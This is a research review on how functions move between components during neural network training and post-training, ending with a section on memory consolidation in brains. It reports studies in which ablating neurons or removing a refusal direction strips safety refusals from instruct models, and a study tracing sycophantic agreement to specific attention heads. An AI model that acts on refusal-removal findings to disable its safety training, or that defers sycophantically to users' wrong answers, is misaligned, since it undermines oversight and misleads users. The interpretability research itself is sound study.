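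Later experiments support this account. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), several learning rules, including one that uses only the sign of each gradient, fitted the training data, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. They differed from the rules that grokked in how much weight remained in directions that don't affect the training outputs. The two groups did not overlap on this measure across nine configurations with three seeds each.

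Weight decay can also destroy a working solution without replacing it. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and amounts of decay. Some runs memorized the data, some grokked, some never fitted the data, and some fitted it and then lost the fit. The paper's example of a run that lost its fit had about ten times as much decay as its example of grokking, and a somewhat lower learning rate.

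### Strategies that compete and share parts

General solutions don't always last, though grokking might suggest they do. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights, is one that can disappear with further training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to label a target image of a handwritten character after seeing eight labeled images. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the target, and each class kept its label throughout training. The network could therefore either copy the label from the prompt or remember it, which is in-weights learning.

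To distinguish in-context learning from memorization, Singh and colleagues tested the networks with randomly reassigned labels, which made memorized labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, even as the training loss kept improving. Depth made no consistent difference, but wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly. A moderate penalty on squared weights seemed to prevent the decline entirely over the training lengths tested. So the penalty that removes memorization in grokking protected in-context learning here, while networks trained without it came to rely on memorization. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* suggests that the cause is the same in both cases, because copying from context is a general solution and incurs a smaller weight penalty than memorization when the dataset is large enough.

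In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller network, a two-layer transformer without MLPs, on a version of the task with two labeled images. It ended up with a hybrid strategy, in which it remembered which label belonged to a character but could produce that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the two labels, the network followed the prompt early in training and its memory later. Both strategies give the same answer on ordinary examples, so accuracy on those examples would not have revealed the switch.

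The change happened in layer 1, where heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to the current token. The layer-2 heads kept copying labels to the output. Putting the final layer-2 weights into checkpoints from after the initial learning phase hardly changed their behavior, whereas freezing the layer-1 weights stopped the switch. Someone monitoring only layer 2 would have seen the same heads still copying labels, even though the network now responded to swapped labels in the opposite way.

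The strategies competed for layer 1 but shared layer 2, and the sharing helped in-context learning appear. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network stalled for a long time, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it layer-2 weights from a network that had ended training with the hybrid. Once the hybrid was fully formed, in-context learning did not return, even on data that allowed both. In-context learning lasted when the matching image in the prompt was identical to the query rather than another drawing of the same character. This suggests that the hybrid had replaced it partly because matching different drawings is harder than recalling a fixed label.

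### Noise in the updates

Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch, so every update is partly noise. In the two-head example, a noisy target would push $a$ and $b by the same amount and never change the split. But in a larger network, different parts respond to different inputs, so noise can change how much each part contributes to the function.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked this out for a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. Its second weight matrix can undo any rotation of the hidden activations by the first. After the network has converged, the gradient corrects errors in the output but nothing corrects a rotation, so small random rotations accumulate. For the simplest kind of input, the drift per step is

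$$D = \frac{1}{16}\,\frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{1-\gamma}\,(n-1)(n+2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ the strength of the penalty on squared weights and $n$ the number of input dimensions. The learning rate enters cubed because noise rotates the network only when it is slightly off a perfect solution. The squared size of an update contributes $\eta^2$, and the typical squared distance from the solution contributes another $\eta$. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the drift per step to an eighth. Representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly.

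The noise can come from inputs the network has learned to ignore. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) found that, in four small architectures, drift increased with the variance and number of the ignored input dimensions. In a nonlinear network that tracked a position on a ring, the positions that hidden units responded to changed over time, while the output stayed nearly perfect.

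### What resists movement

In the two-head example, B can take over from A without anything else changing. In a real network, later components have adapted to the format they receive, so a change in one place requires matching changes elsewhere. In the linear network, for example, rotating only the first matrix would ruin the output. Format also limited which weights could be reused in the two-layer transformer. Singh and colleagues took layer-2 weights from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy. Weights from roughly 10 to 32 million sequences into training could support in-context learning, but later ones had become too specialized.

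Taking on a role may also make a component harder to move. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues compared each component's causal effect on bracket matching with how steeply the loss rises when that component's weights change. The two measures tended to change together between checkpoints, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, although much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model.

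A lower learning rate slows the movement. Under the cubic law, a rate ten times lower cuts the drift per step to a thousandth, though the law describes plain gradient descent in linear networks, not the optimizers that train language models. Common implementations of weight decay also multiply the decay at each step by the learning rate, so the movement it causes slows in proportion to the rate.

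Low-rank fine-tuning, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank correction to each chosen matrix. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction has 32,768 adjustable numbers instead of about 4.2 million. Weight decay shrinks only the correction, which pulls the model back toward its original arrangement rather than toward the one with the smallest weights. But low rank limits only how many directions can change, not how large the change can be, so even a rank-1 correction could move the function from A to B. These points follow from LoRA's design, not from measurements of whether functions move less under it.

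### Evidence from language models

Researchers could vary the suspected cause in these small networks and watch the effect, but the evidence for language models is mostly indirect. Kobayashi and colleagues note that GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 used substantial weight decay, and they find signs of its rank-reducing effect in LLaMA 2's weights. Yao and colleagues point out that their shrinking agreement circuit resembles grokking, but they studied released checkpoints, so they could not vary weight decay. Singh and colleagues (2023) did not test whether large language models lose in-context learning, but they found that two properties of natural language, its many distinct items and its skewed word frequencies, delay this loss.

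*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the causes. Wilam followed 169 pieces of Python grammar through the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B, over two trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and listed the 5% of MLP neurons that responded most strongly to each piece. The lists were still changing at the end of training. For the 16 pieces where the grammar determines the next token, the loss on that token had mostly stopped falling after 4% of training. At the end of training, removing the neurons listed at that point raised this loss by 0.40 more than removing random ones. Removing the neurons listed at the 4% mark instead raised it by only 0.14 more than removing random ones, which was not distinguishable from chance.

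Random drift alone doesn't fit the evidence. It would produce a steady rate of change and slower change for frequent constructs, but the change slowed over training and frequency made no difference. The weights in the one layer Wilam measured also moved less than they would in a random walk. Movement among equivalent solutions fits better, because 57% of the neurons that dropped off a list later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were also off it. This suggests a lasting pool of capable neurons, with different members active at different times. The role of weight decay is unclear, because the developers did not publish their setting and the weights in that layer grew by more than 80%.

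This single training run can't show why the change slowed, because the model had less left to learn as training went on. The change slowed further when the learning rate fell in a final phase, but the training data changed at the same time. Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one.

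## Do fine-tuning and alignment training use the same components or new ones?

Pretraining keeps the same objective throughout, and functions that move during it usually stay near the same depth. Post-training, the fine-tuning stages that follow, changes the data and often the objective. It turns a base model, which only continues text, into an instruct model that answers questions and declines some of them. Some researchers think post-training reuses existing components and changes how strongly they act, while others think it brings new components into use or moves functions to different ones. Both views have evidence, largely because some studies measure whole attention heads, which tend to look stable, and others measure single neurons and connections, which tend to look less stable.

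### Attention heads mostly keep their roles

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The prompt places objects in seven labeled boxes ("The apple is in Box F"), and the model must complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Using path patching, they found 72 heads that pass along the position of the right object, so that the last heads in the chain can look up the object. They replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. They repeated this in three fine-tuned versions of the model, keeping the same 72 heads.

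| Model | Further training | Accuracy, intact model | Accuracy, only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Guessing would score 14%, and random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% or less. In the arithmetic models, the old heads alone did better than the whole base model had, so fine-tuning improved an existing circuit. But the old heads account for less than half of the 16-point gain. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original ones. Because these circuits are so much larger than the original, their Jaccard overlap with it can't exceed 0.41.

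The experiment left every MLP running, so it can't show whether the neurons feeding these heads stayed the same.

Pandere and colleagues found a similar pattern when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. They gave models a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and then had them complete the same sentence. Three base models followed the false statement 65% to 87% of the time, while their instruct versions did so 22% to 37% of the time. The overlap between the ten most important heads before tuning and the ten most important after it was 0.67 to 0.82, above the 0.6 cut-off the researchers had set for calling them the same heads. The median layer of the important heads moved by at most two layers.

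Ablating the five heads that pull most strongly toward the prompt lowered the rate by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the instruct models. The instruct models started from lower rates, though. As a share of the starting rate, the drop was 46% to 95% in the base models and 38% to 92% in the instruct models. Ablating random heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect.

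Sycophancy is closer to a safety problem. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly until the user states a wrong answer. A few attention heads in the early and middle layers carry the user's opinion, and later heads retrieve the answer. Agreement with the user fell from 100% to 13.5% when the researchers replaced the outputs of the top four opinion heads with those from a prompt that didn't include the opinion.

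Seven of the instruct model's ten strongest opinion heads were also among the base model's top ten, as were nine of its ten strongest retrieval heads. The retrieval heads had almost the same average effect in both models (0.117 and 0.118), while the opinion heads' average effect rose from 0.051 to 0.116. Choosing heads for their strength in the instruct model exaggerates this increase, but effects across all the early heads still grew by about a third. So this post-training seems to have strengthened an existing route to sycophancy.

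None of these comparisons includes a baseline from repeating the search on a single model. Noise in the search could explain a low overlap between two sets of heads, but it is unlikely to produce a high one, so the missing baseline matters less here. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also found that the heads representing which task a prompt calls for are largely the same in base and instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and have comparable causal effects.

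### Learning a task the base model can't do

In all of these cases, the base model already had some version of the behavior. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* instead studies math tasks chosen because the base models did poorly on them, such as adding and subtracting numbers or finding least common multiples. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA and searched for circuits at successive checkpoints. Between checkpoints, the share of connections that changed was two to three times the share of components that changed. Components that joined the circuit were mostly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The changes shrank as accuracy rose.

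This is the best evidence here that fine-tuning brings in new parts, but it isn't evidence that a behavior moved. The circuit from before fine-tuning reproduced the output of a model that mostly got the answers wrong, so there was no working behavior to move. The contrast between components and connections also partly results from the method, because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so connections will nearly always change more.

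Changes in connections can still matter a lot. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls an estimate toward it. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared 66% to 71% of their connections. The circuits in base and instruct models shared almost as many, 64% to 66%.

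Despite the similar overlap, circuits transferred much less reliably between base and instruct models than between anchors in the same model, where circuits for low anchors worked nearly as well on high anchors and vice versa. On low anchors, Qwen2.5-7B's own top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the effect, while the top 5% from its instruct version recovered only 29%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own connections recovered 41%, and the base model's recovered 17%. Pandere and colleagues suggest that tools for steering or pruning heads should transfer from base models to instruct models. That may well be true of heads, but a method that relies on a small set of connections needs to be retested after tuning.

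### Following heads from one training stage to the next

Comparing a base model with a finished instruct model can't show when a change happened. *Ghost Heads Across Training* followed the attention heads of OLMo-3-7B through pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the model's developers pretrained it on 6 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on 100 billion more from a different mixture. In the RL-Zero version, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, starts from the base model with no supervised fine-tuning first.

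The study measured each head's importance on math problems in two ways. Greedy patching checks whether restoring a head's activation makes the correct answer the model's top choice again. Distributional patching measures how much restoring the activation changes the probabilities of all the possible answers. The two usually agreed, but some heads, called ghost heads in the study, scored high on greedy patching and close to zero on distributional patching. This can happen when the correct answer is almost the top choice. If restoring a head raises the correct answer's probability from 49% to 51%, the top choice changes but the probabilities barely do.

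Ghost heads, which the greedy measure identifies even though they contribute very little, peaked whenever the training objective changed and then faded within each stage. Someone who used only the greedy measure just after such a change could therefore wrongly report that new heads had taken over. Mid-training concentrated the effects in a few heads that both measures identified.

Reinforcement learning did not bring the ghost heads back. It made the model more likely to solve a problem on the first try but did not increase the share of problems it could solve in 32 tries. Two further tests suggested that reinforcement learning changed the whole model diffusely rather than reorganizing particular circuits. If so, searching for a few changed heads would miss most of its effect.

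### Layers stay the same while neurons seem to change

The result is most stable for factual knowledge. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning alone or all of post-training. They used pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked the model whether each was true. They patched activations from the true statement into the false one, one layer and one token at a time, and measured how far the answer shifted from "FALSE" to "TRUE".

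The result is a map of layers and tokens for each model. Across seven sets of statements, including facts taken from the fine-tuning data, the maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its two post-trained versions had correlations of 0.979 to 0.998. Mistral-7B gave similar results.

The experiment can't show that the storage of facts is as fixed as these correlations suggest. Replacing the subject's activation in the earliest layers is nearly the same as changing the word, so it should restore the right answer in any competent model. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides any differences there. The maps do show that the subject's information reaches later tokens at about the same depth as before. Because each patch replaces everything in the residual stream at that point, the result doesn't identify which MLP neurons supplied the fact.

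Activations patched from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Post-training had kept the old representations usable and added new ones at the same layers, a change the maps had not shown.

The strongest evidence that training replaces components rather than reusing them comes from individual neurons. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) ranked MLP neurons by how differently they respond to two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, then compared the top 200 in base and instruct models.

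| Task | Shared by Llama-3.2-1B and its instruct version | Shared by Qwen2.5-3B and its instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 17 of 200 (8.5%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| Capital cities | 29 of 200 (14.5%) | 58 of 200 (29%) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 39 of 200 (19.5%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

Tuning hardly changed which layers the neurons were in. In Llama, 81% to 89% of them were in the last three layers before tuning, and 83% to 87% after. But the ranking favors layers with large activations, which may explain why the neurons for three such different tasks all seem to be in the same layers.

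Ablating the top 0.1% of neurons in the instruct models reduced refusal from 90% to 34% of harmful requests in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ablating the corresponding neurons in base models had much less effect, but most of these models rarely refused to begin with.

### Would two searches of the same model agree better?

Herring and colleagues compared the results of one search per model, and the lists seem to rest on only eight prompts of each kind, so a few unusual prompts could change which neurons reach the top 200. The figures for capital cities and agreement also cast doubt on the result. Base models can already do both tasks, and there is little reason to expect instruction tuning to change how they do them. If tuning were replacing the neurons behind particular behaviors, refusal should differ from these two tasks much more clearly than it does.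 In Qwen, agreement kept even fewer neurons than refusal did.

Repeated searches of the same model generally agree more than this, though sometimes only slightly. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* resampled the prompts 100 times and found an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 between the resulting circuits. Two lists of 200 with that overlap would share about 144 entries, but this is only a rough guide because the circuits consist of connections, not neurons. Circuits were less stable in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B than in the older GPT-2 small.

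*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) reports a test closer to refusal. The test used ten datasets to identify the weights that matter for safety in the same model. The overlap between the resulting sets of weights ranged from 0.28 to 0.72, depending on the method and model. In one case, excluding weights that also matter for general usefulness lowered the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18. Herring and colleagues found overlaps of 0.04 to 0.17 on the same scale.

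So repeated searches would probably agree with each other more than the base and instruct lists do. Some of the turnover is therefore probably real, but how much is unknown. The most direct test would be to ablate the base model's 200 neurons in the instruct model.

Neurons also look more stable when researchers select them in other ways. Du and colleagues identified entropy neurons, which change a model's confidence without changing which answer it prefers. They can find these neurons from the weights alone, so the choice of prompts adds no noise, and the sets in base and post-trained models overlapped heavily. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studied neurons that act as backups when others are suppressed. It compared four of them between Llama-3-8B and its instruct version, and all four acted as backups in both models. These four were hand-picked, so the result shows that some neurons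 keep their roles but doesn't establish that most do.

There is still some reason to expect more change in neurons than in attention heads. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that post-training changed MLP weights more than attention weights on average, but the size of a weight change doesn't show what the change does.

### Old features, new inputs

Many neurons can contribute to a direction in activation space that represents a concept, so the direction may survive even if some of those neurons change. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) proposed that tuning mostly keeps a model's existing features but changes which inputs activate them. The researchers fitted sparse autoencoders to six base models and applied them to the instruct versions. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the share of variation in activations that the autoencoders left unexplained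 by about 5%, and switching to the instruct model's activations added only another 2% to 3%.

The two models' activations differed substantially on some tokens, typically 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the base features still described the instruct model's activations fairly well, but the overlap between the features active in the two models was only 0.1 to 0.5. Some of that difference is due to selection, since these are the tokens where the models' activations differ most.

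The refusal experiment is more informative. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 base features that respond most selectively to harmful requests in the base Gemma-2-2B model, and the 64 that do so in the instruct model. Only five features appeared on both lists. The researchers then combined the features on the instruct model's list to approximate its refusal direction as closely as possible. Removing this approximation lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. An approximation built from the base model's list lowered it only to about 70%. The features that control refusal in the instruct model therefore already had counterparts in the base model, where they responded to other things.

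This shows that old features are enough to control refusal, but it doesn't rule out new ones. The approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it captured about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest could include features created by tuning, which an autoencoder fitted to the base model could not have learned.

### Truthfulness transfers, but refusal mostly doesn't

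Du and colleagues also compared the truthfulness direction, computed as the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, before and after post-training. The two directions were very similar. Steering the post-trained Llama models with the base model's direction worked about as well as steering them with their own.

Their refusal directions, which contrast harmful with harmless requests, gave a very different result. They removed each direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see whether the model would stop refusing harmful requests, and added it to see whether the model would start refusing harmless ones.

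| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The instruct model itself | 1% | 100% |
| The model after supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction was almost useless here, but "relocation" is too strong a word for what happened. Post-training seems to have developed a weak tendency into a reliable behavior along a different direction. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its direction lowered that only to 17%. The direction may mostly have captured the difference in subject matter between harmful and harmless requests. It had some connection with refusal, though, because adding it made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests and the supervised model 85%.

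Transfer from an instruct model to its base model works better. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which a refusal direction from an instruct model also controlled refusal in its base model. The later layers of a base model can therefore already turn that direction into a refusal. Post-training may largely add the link from harmful requests to the direction, which would fit the finding that old features come to respond to new inputs.

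### What carries over at each level

These results are compatible, because an attention head reads from thousands of neurons and can keep its role while many of them change. When researchers apply a method developed on a base model to a tuned version, the layer is the safest choice to carry over, at least for behaviors the base model already has. The important heads are usually the same too, but their strength can change, and a model that learns a harder task may depend on extra ones. Researchers should search for the important neurons again after tuning, since nobody has shown how much of the turnover is noise. Features can keep their meaning but respond to different inputs, so a monitor based on one needs new thresholds and tests. Whether a direction carries over depends on how well the base model already represents the property, and it represents truth well. A refusal direction should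 come from a model that has already had safety training, and researchers should check it again after each later training stage, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal.

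## What do memory consolidation and reconsolidation in the brain predict for networks?

Neuroscientists have studied a similar problem in brains since 1957, when Scoville and Milner described patients with surgical damage to the hippocampus. The patients could barely form new memories and had forgotten much of the period just before the operation, but their older memories were relatively intact. This suggested that memories depend on the hippocampus at first and on something else later. Researchers can now test this idea by silencing a region of an animal's brain at a chosen time after the animal learns something, which is similar to ablating a network component at a chosen checkpoint.

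### A memory that changes places

Much of the evidence comes from contextual fear conditioning. Researchers put a mouse in a distinctive chamber and give it mild electric shocks. When they return the mouse to the chamber, it freezes, and the share of time it spends frozen indicates how well it remembers.

In *Tracking the Time-Dependent Role of the Hippocampus in Memory Recall Using DREADDs*, Varela, Weiss and colleagues (2016) used a virus to give neurons throughout the hippocampus of 12 mice an artificial receptor, so that a drug that otherwise has little effect on the brain would silence them. They tested each mouse with the drug and with an inactive injection. The two later dates have two figures for the drug because the mice received it twice.

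| Time after training | Time frozen, hippocampus active | Time frozen, hippocampus silenced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 days | 32.9% | 6.2% |
| 4 weeks | 47.8% | 28.5% and 30.8% |
| 7 weeks | 38.4% | 32.8% and 36.5% |

Silencing the hippocampus nearly abolished recall after a day or two but made no significant difference after seven weeks. The four-week result is unclear because the drop just missed statistical significance but became significant when the researchers left out two mice with few of the artificial receptors. The drug still worked at the end of the experiment. When the same mice learned to fear a new chamber, silencing the hippocampus lowered their freezing there from 63.9% to 32.8%.

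As a memory comes to depend less on the hippocampus, it depends more on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region toward the front of the brain. *Integrating Spatial Working Memory and Remote Memory* describes an experiment in which Frankland and colleagues injected this region with the anesthetic lidocaine 1, 3, 18 or 36 days after training. Mice injected on day 1 or 3 remembered normally, while those injected on day 18 or 36 froze much less. According to *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories*, inactivating the nearby prelimbic cortex at 18 and 36 days did not disrupt the memory.

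*Temporal Flexibility of Systems Consolidation and the Synaptic Occupancy/Reset Theory (SORT)* (Quillfeldt, 2019) reports an experiment that tested the hippocampus and the anterior cingulate on the same schedule. Silencing the hippocampus impaired recall at 1, 20 and 35 days but not at 45 days, while silencing the anterior cingulate impaired it only at 45 days.

Neuroscientists call this gradual reorganization systems consolidation. It fits the definition of relocation used for networks, because the behavior persists while one site becomes less necessary for it and another becomes more necessary.

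In the standard theory, the hippocampus records an event quickly and then replays it many times, perhaps mostly during sleep. Each replay slightly strengthens connections in the cortex, until the cortex can support recall alone. *Role of adult neurogenesis in hippocampal-cortical memory consolidation* (Kitamura and Inokuchi, 2014) describes supporting evidence from Lesburguères and colleagues. Blocking activity in the hippocampus every day for the first 15 days after learning impaired memory at 30 days, but blocking it from day 16 to day 30 did not. Blocking the orbitofrontal cortex, which supports older memories, during either period impaired memory.

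The time it takes for recall to stop depending on the hippocampus can change. In Quillfeldt's laboratory, the hippocampus became unnecessary sooner when animals learned other tasks in the meantime, and later when they revisited the chamber a few times without a shock. Kitamura and Inokuchi also describe work in which suppressing the growth of new hippocampal neurons made recall depend on the hippocampus for longer. Wheel running, which promotes that growth, shortened the period without memory loss. Kitamura and Inokuchi suggest that new neurons disrupt old circuits and so help clear memories from the hippocampus.

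### Does the hippocampus really drop out?

Lesions and drugs act over minutes to weeks. Goshen, Brodsky and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamics of Retrieval Strategies for Remote Memories*, instead used light to silence neurons in CA1, part of the hippocampus, only during the memory test, and got a very different result. Four weeks after training, mice with silenced neurons froze 14% of the time, compared with 70% for control mice. At 12 weeks, the figures were 9% and 30%. When the researchers switched on the light partway through a test, mice that had already recognized the chamber largely stopped freezing.

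Goshen and colleagues suspected that slower methods of silencing give other regions time to compensate, so they kept the light that silences CA1 on from 30 minutes before the test. Mice with month-old memories then froze about as much as controls (68% and 70%). When the researchers silenced CA1 only during a test the next day, the same mice again had poor recall. Prolonged silencing still blocked recall of day-old memories, so the light was still working. This comparison had only a handful of mice per group, but a marker of neural activity also supports the idea that other regions compensate. Activity in the anterior cingulate fell below normal when CA1 was silenced only during the test, and rose above normal when it was silenced for longer.

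The brain may normally use the hippocampus to recall old memories but manage without it when it has time to adjust. This could explain why silencing the hippocampus had no clear effect at seven weeks in Varela and colleagues' experiment, since they gave the drug an hour before each test.

Theories of consolidation differ on what the hippocampus contributes to old memories. Park and Kaang (2026) compare them in *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* and argue that the hippocampus stays involved. In multiple trace theory, the hippocampus keeps the details of an event while the cortex supports a more general memory. In indexing theory, a few hippocampal neurons keep an index of the cortical cells that store the event. *An inhibitory hippocampal–thalamic pathway modulates remote memory retrieval* found that mice needed a sparse connection from the hippocampus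 to the thalamus to recall old memories but not recent ones. Memories may also reorganize within the hippocampus. In work listed in *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, new neurons altered hippocampal circuits and memories became less precise.

Evidence is mixed on whether old memories need the hippocampus for their details. After the seven-week test, Varela and colleagues put their mice in an unfamiliar chamber. The mice froze about 17% of the time there, compared with 37% in the training chamber, and silencing the hippocampus did not change either rate. So an old memory can stay fairly specific without the hippocampus.

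It is therefore safer to say that the cortex becomes necessary than to say that the memory leaves the hippocampus. The same caution applies to networks, because a model that still works after someone ablates a component may not use that component, or may normally use it but have a backup.

### Cells recruited before they are needed

The cortical site begins to form during learning. Neuroscientists call the group of neurons that stores a memory an engram. *Memory persistence* (Merlo, Belluscio and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers tagged neurons in the prefrontal cortex that were active during learning. Soon after learning, stimulating these neurons with light could produce recall, but natural reminders could not activate them. An engram in this state is called silent. Over time, the cortical engram matures with input from the hippocampus, and natural reminders begin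 to activate it. The hippocampal engram then becomes silent.

Later recall also appears to require activity in the cortex during learning. When Lesburguères and colleagues blocked the orbitofrontal cortex only during learning, the animals still remembered after seven days but had trouble remembering later. A test in the first week would have missed the region's role in the memory.

Earlier learning can change where a new memory starts. In *Prior fear learning enables the rapid assimilation of new fear memories*, Concina, Renna and colleagues (2022) taught rats that a tone signaled a shock, then blocked activity in a higher auditory area of the cortex a day later. This impaired memory of the tone only in rats that had learned to fear a different tone two weeks before. In those rats, the area was necessary for the new memory within an hour of learning. Hearing the earlier tone without a shock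 didn't make the area necessary, nor did learning to fear a smell.

The effect also depended on the time between the lessons. Blocking the auditory area did not impair the second memory when the lessons were 7 or 24 hours apart, or when the researchers had also blocked that area the day after the first lesson. Earlier learning therefore seems to prepare the cortex to store similar memories directly. Concina and colleagues found similar results for contextual fear in the anterior cingulate.

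### Recall can reopen a stored memory

Neurons have to make new proteins to form a long-term memory. Drugs that block protein production impair a memory if researchers give them within about an hour of training, but not once the memory has stabilized. In 2000, Nader, Schafe and LeDoux showed that recall can make a memory vulnerable again. They reminded rats of an established fear, then infused one of these drugs, anisomycin, into the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The drug disrupted the memory when they gave it immediately after the reminder but not six hours later. Reconsolidation is the process by which a memory becomes stable again after recall.

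Recall can also affect which brain regions a memory depends on. *A Computational Model of Systems Memory Reconsolidation* (Helfer and Shultz, 2019) reviews experiments in which researchers damaged the hippocampus long after training. A 45-day-old memory survived the damage unless the animal had just been reminded of it. If the researchers waited 48 hours after the reminder before damaging the hippocampus, the memory survived.

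Ishikawa, Fukushima and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal neurogenesis enhancers promote forgetting of remote fear memory after hippocampal reactivation*, returned mice to the chamber four weeks after training for 3 or 10 minutes without a shock, then infused anisomycin into the hippocampus. Only the mice given the 10-minute reminder remembered poorly the next day. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave mice a 10-minute reminder and inactivated the hippocampus with lidocaine a day later. This impaired recall, but the mice remembered normally the following day without the drug, which showed that the memory had survived and that recalling it had come to depend on the hippocampus again.

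The lidocaine experiment had no group that got a short reminder or no reminder, so the claim that a reminder makes memories need the hippocampus again depends on other evidence that four-week-old memories don't normally need it. Varela and colleagues' unclear result at four weeks makes that less certain. But other measurements in the lidocaine study support the claim. The 10-minute reminder activated CA1 and CA3, two parts of the hippocampus, while the 3-minute reminder did not. Memantine, a drug that promotes the growth of new hippocampal neurons, weakened eight-week-old memories only after a long reminder.

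It is unclear how long the change lasts. Helfer and Shultz describe an experiment by Einarsson and colleagues in which, six hours after a reminder, recall survived the loss of either the hippocampus or the anterior cingulate, but not both. At 24 hours, recall depended on the anterior cingulate alone in that experiment, but Ishikawa and colleagues found that it depended on the hippocampus. The memory also may not return to the same neurons, as Park and Kaang cite evidence that reconsolidation recruits new hippocampal engram cells. Recall can also change what an animal remembers. In *Reminders reinstate context specificity to generalized remote memories in rats*, a reminder made a month-old memory specific to the training chamber again.

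Recall often fails to trigger reconsolidation. Merlo and colleagues explain that recall must involve a moderate prediction error, a mismatch between what the animal expects and what happens, and that even this may not be enough. Older and stronger memories need longer reminders, but a very long or repeated reminder leads instead to extinction, in which the animal learns that the chamber is now safe. Extinction overrides the original memory without erasing it, so the fear can return. In people, some attempts to weaken fear by giving the drug propranolol around the time of recall have failed, apparently because recall did not make the memory changeable. Several laboratories infused protein blockers into the hippocampus of animals after a reminder and disrupted week-old memories but not very old ones.

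### A neural network with two kinds of stability

Helfer and Shultz built a small artificial network that undergoes consolidation and reconsolidation. It has four regions of 25 units each, representing the hippocampus, the anterior cingulate and two sensory areas. During training, one sensory area receives a cue pattern and the other receives a shock pattern. The network links the two through randomly chosen units in the hippocampus and the anterior cingulate. To test recall, the researchers present only the cue and measure how closely the other sensory area reproduces the shock pattern.

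Connections grow stronger when the units at both ends are active together. Each connection has a capacity $c$ that limits its strength, and each learning event increases it by

$$\Delta c = \mu(C_{\max} - c)$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible capacity and $\mu$ is the learning rate. Starting from zero, the capacity after $n$ events is therefore

$$c_n = C_{\max}\left[1-(1-\mu)^n\right]$$

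The hippocampus has a higher learning rate than the anterior cingulate. For illustration, suppose the rates are 0.5 and 0.05. After one event, hippocampal connections have reached half their maximum capacity and cingulate connections 5%. The cingulate connections need 14 events to reach half, since $1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$. Replay provides these events. At every time step, the model activates a learned pattern in the hippocampus, lets the whole network settle, and strengthens the connections between active units.

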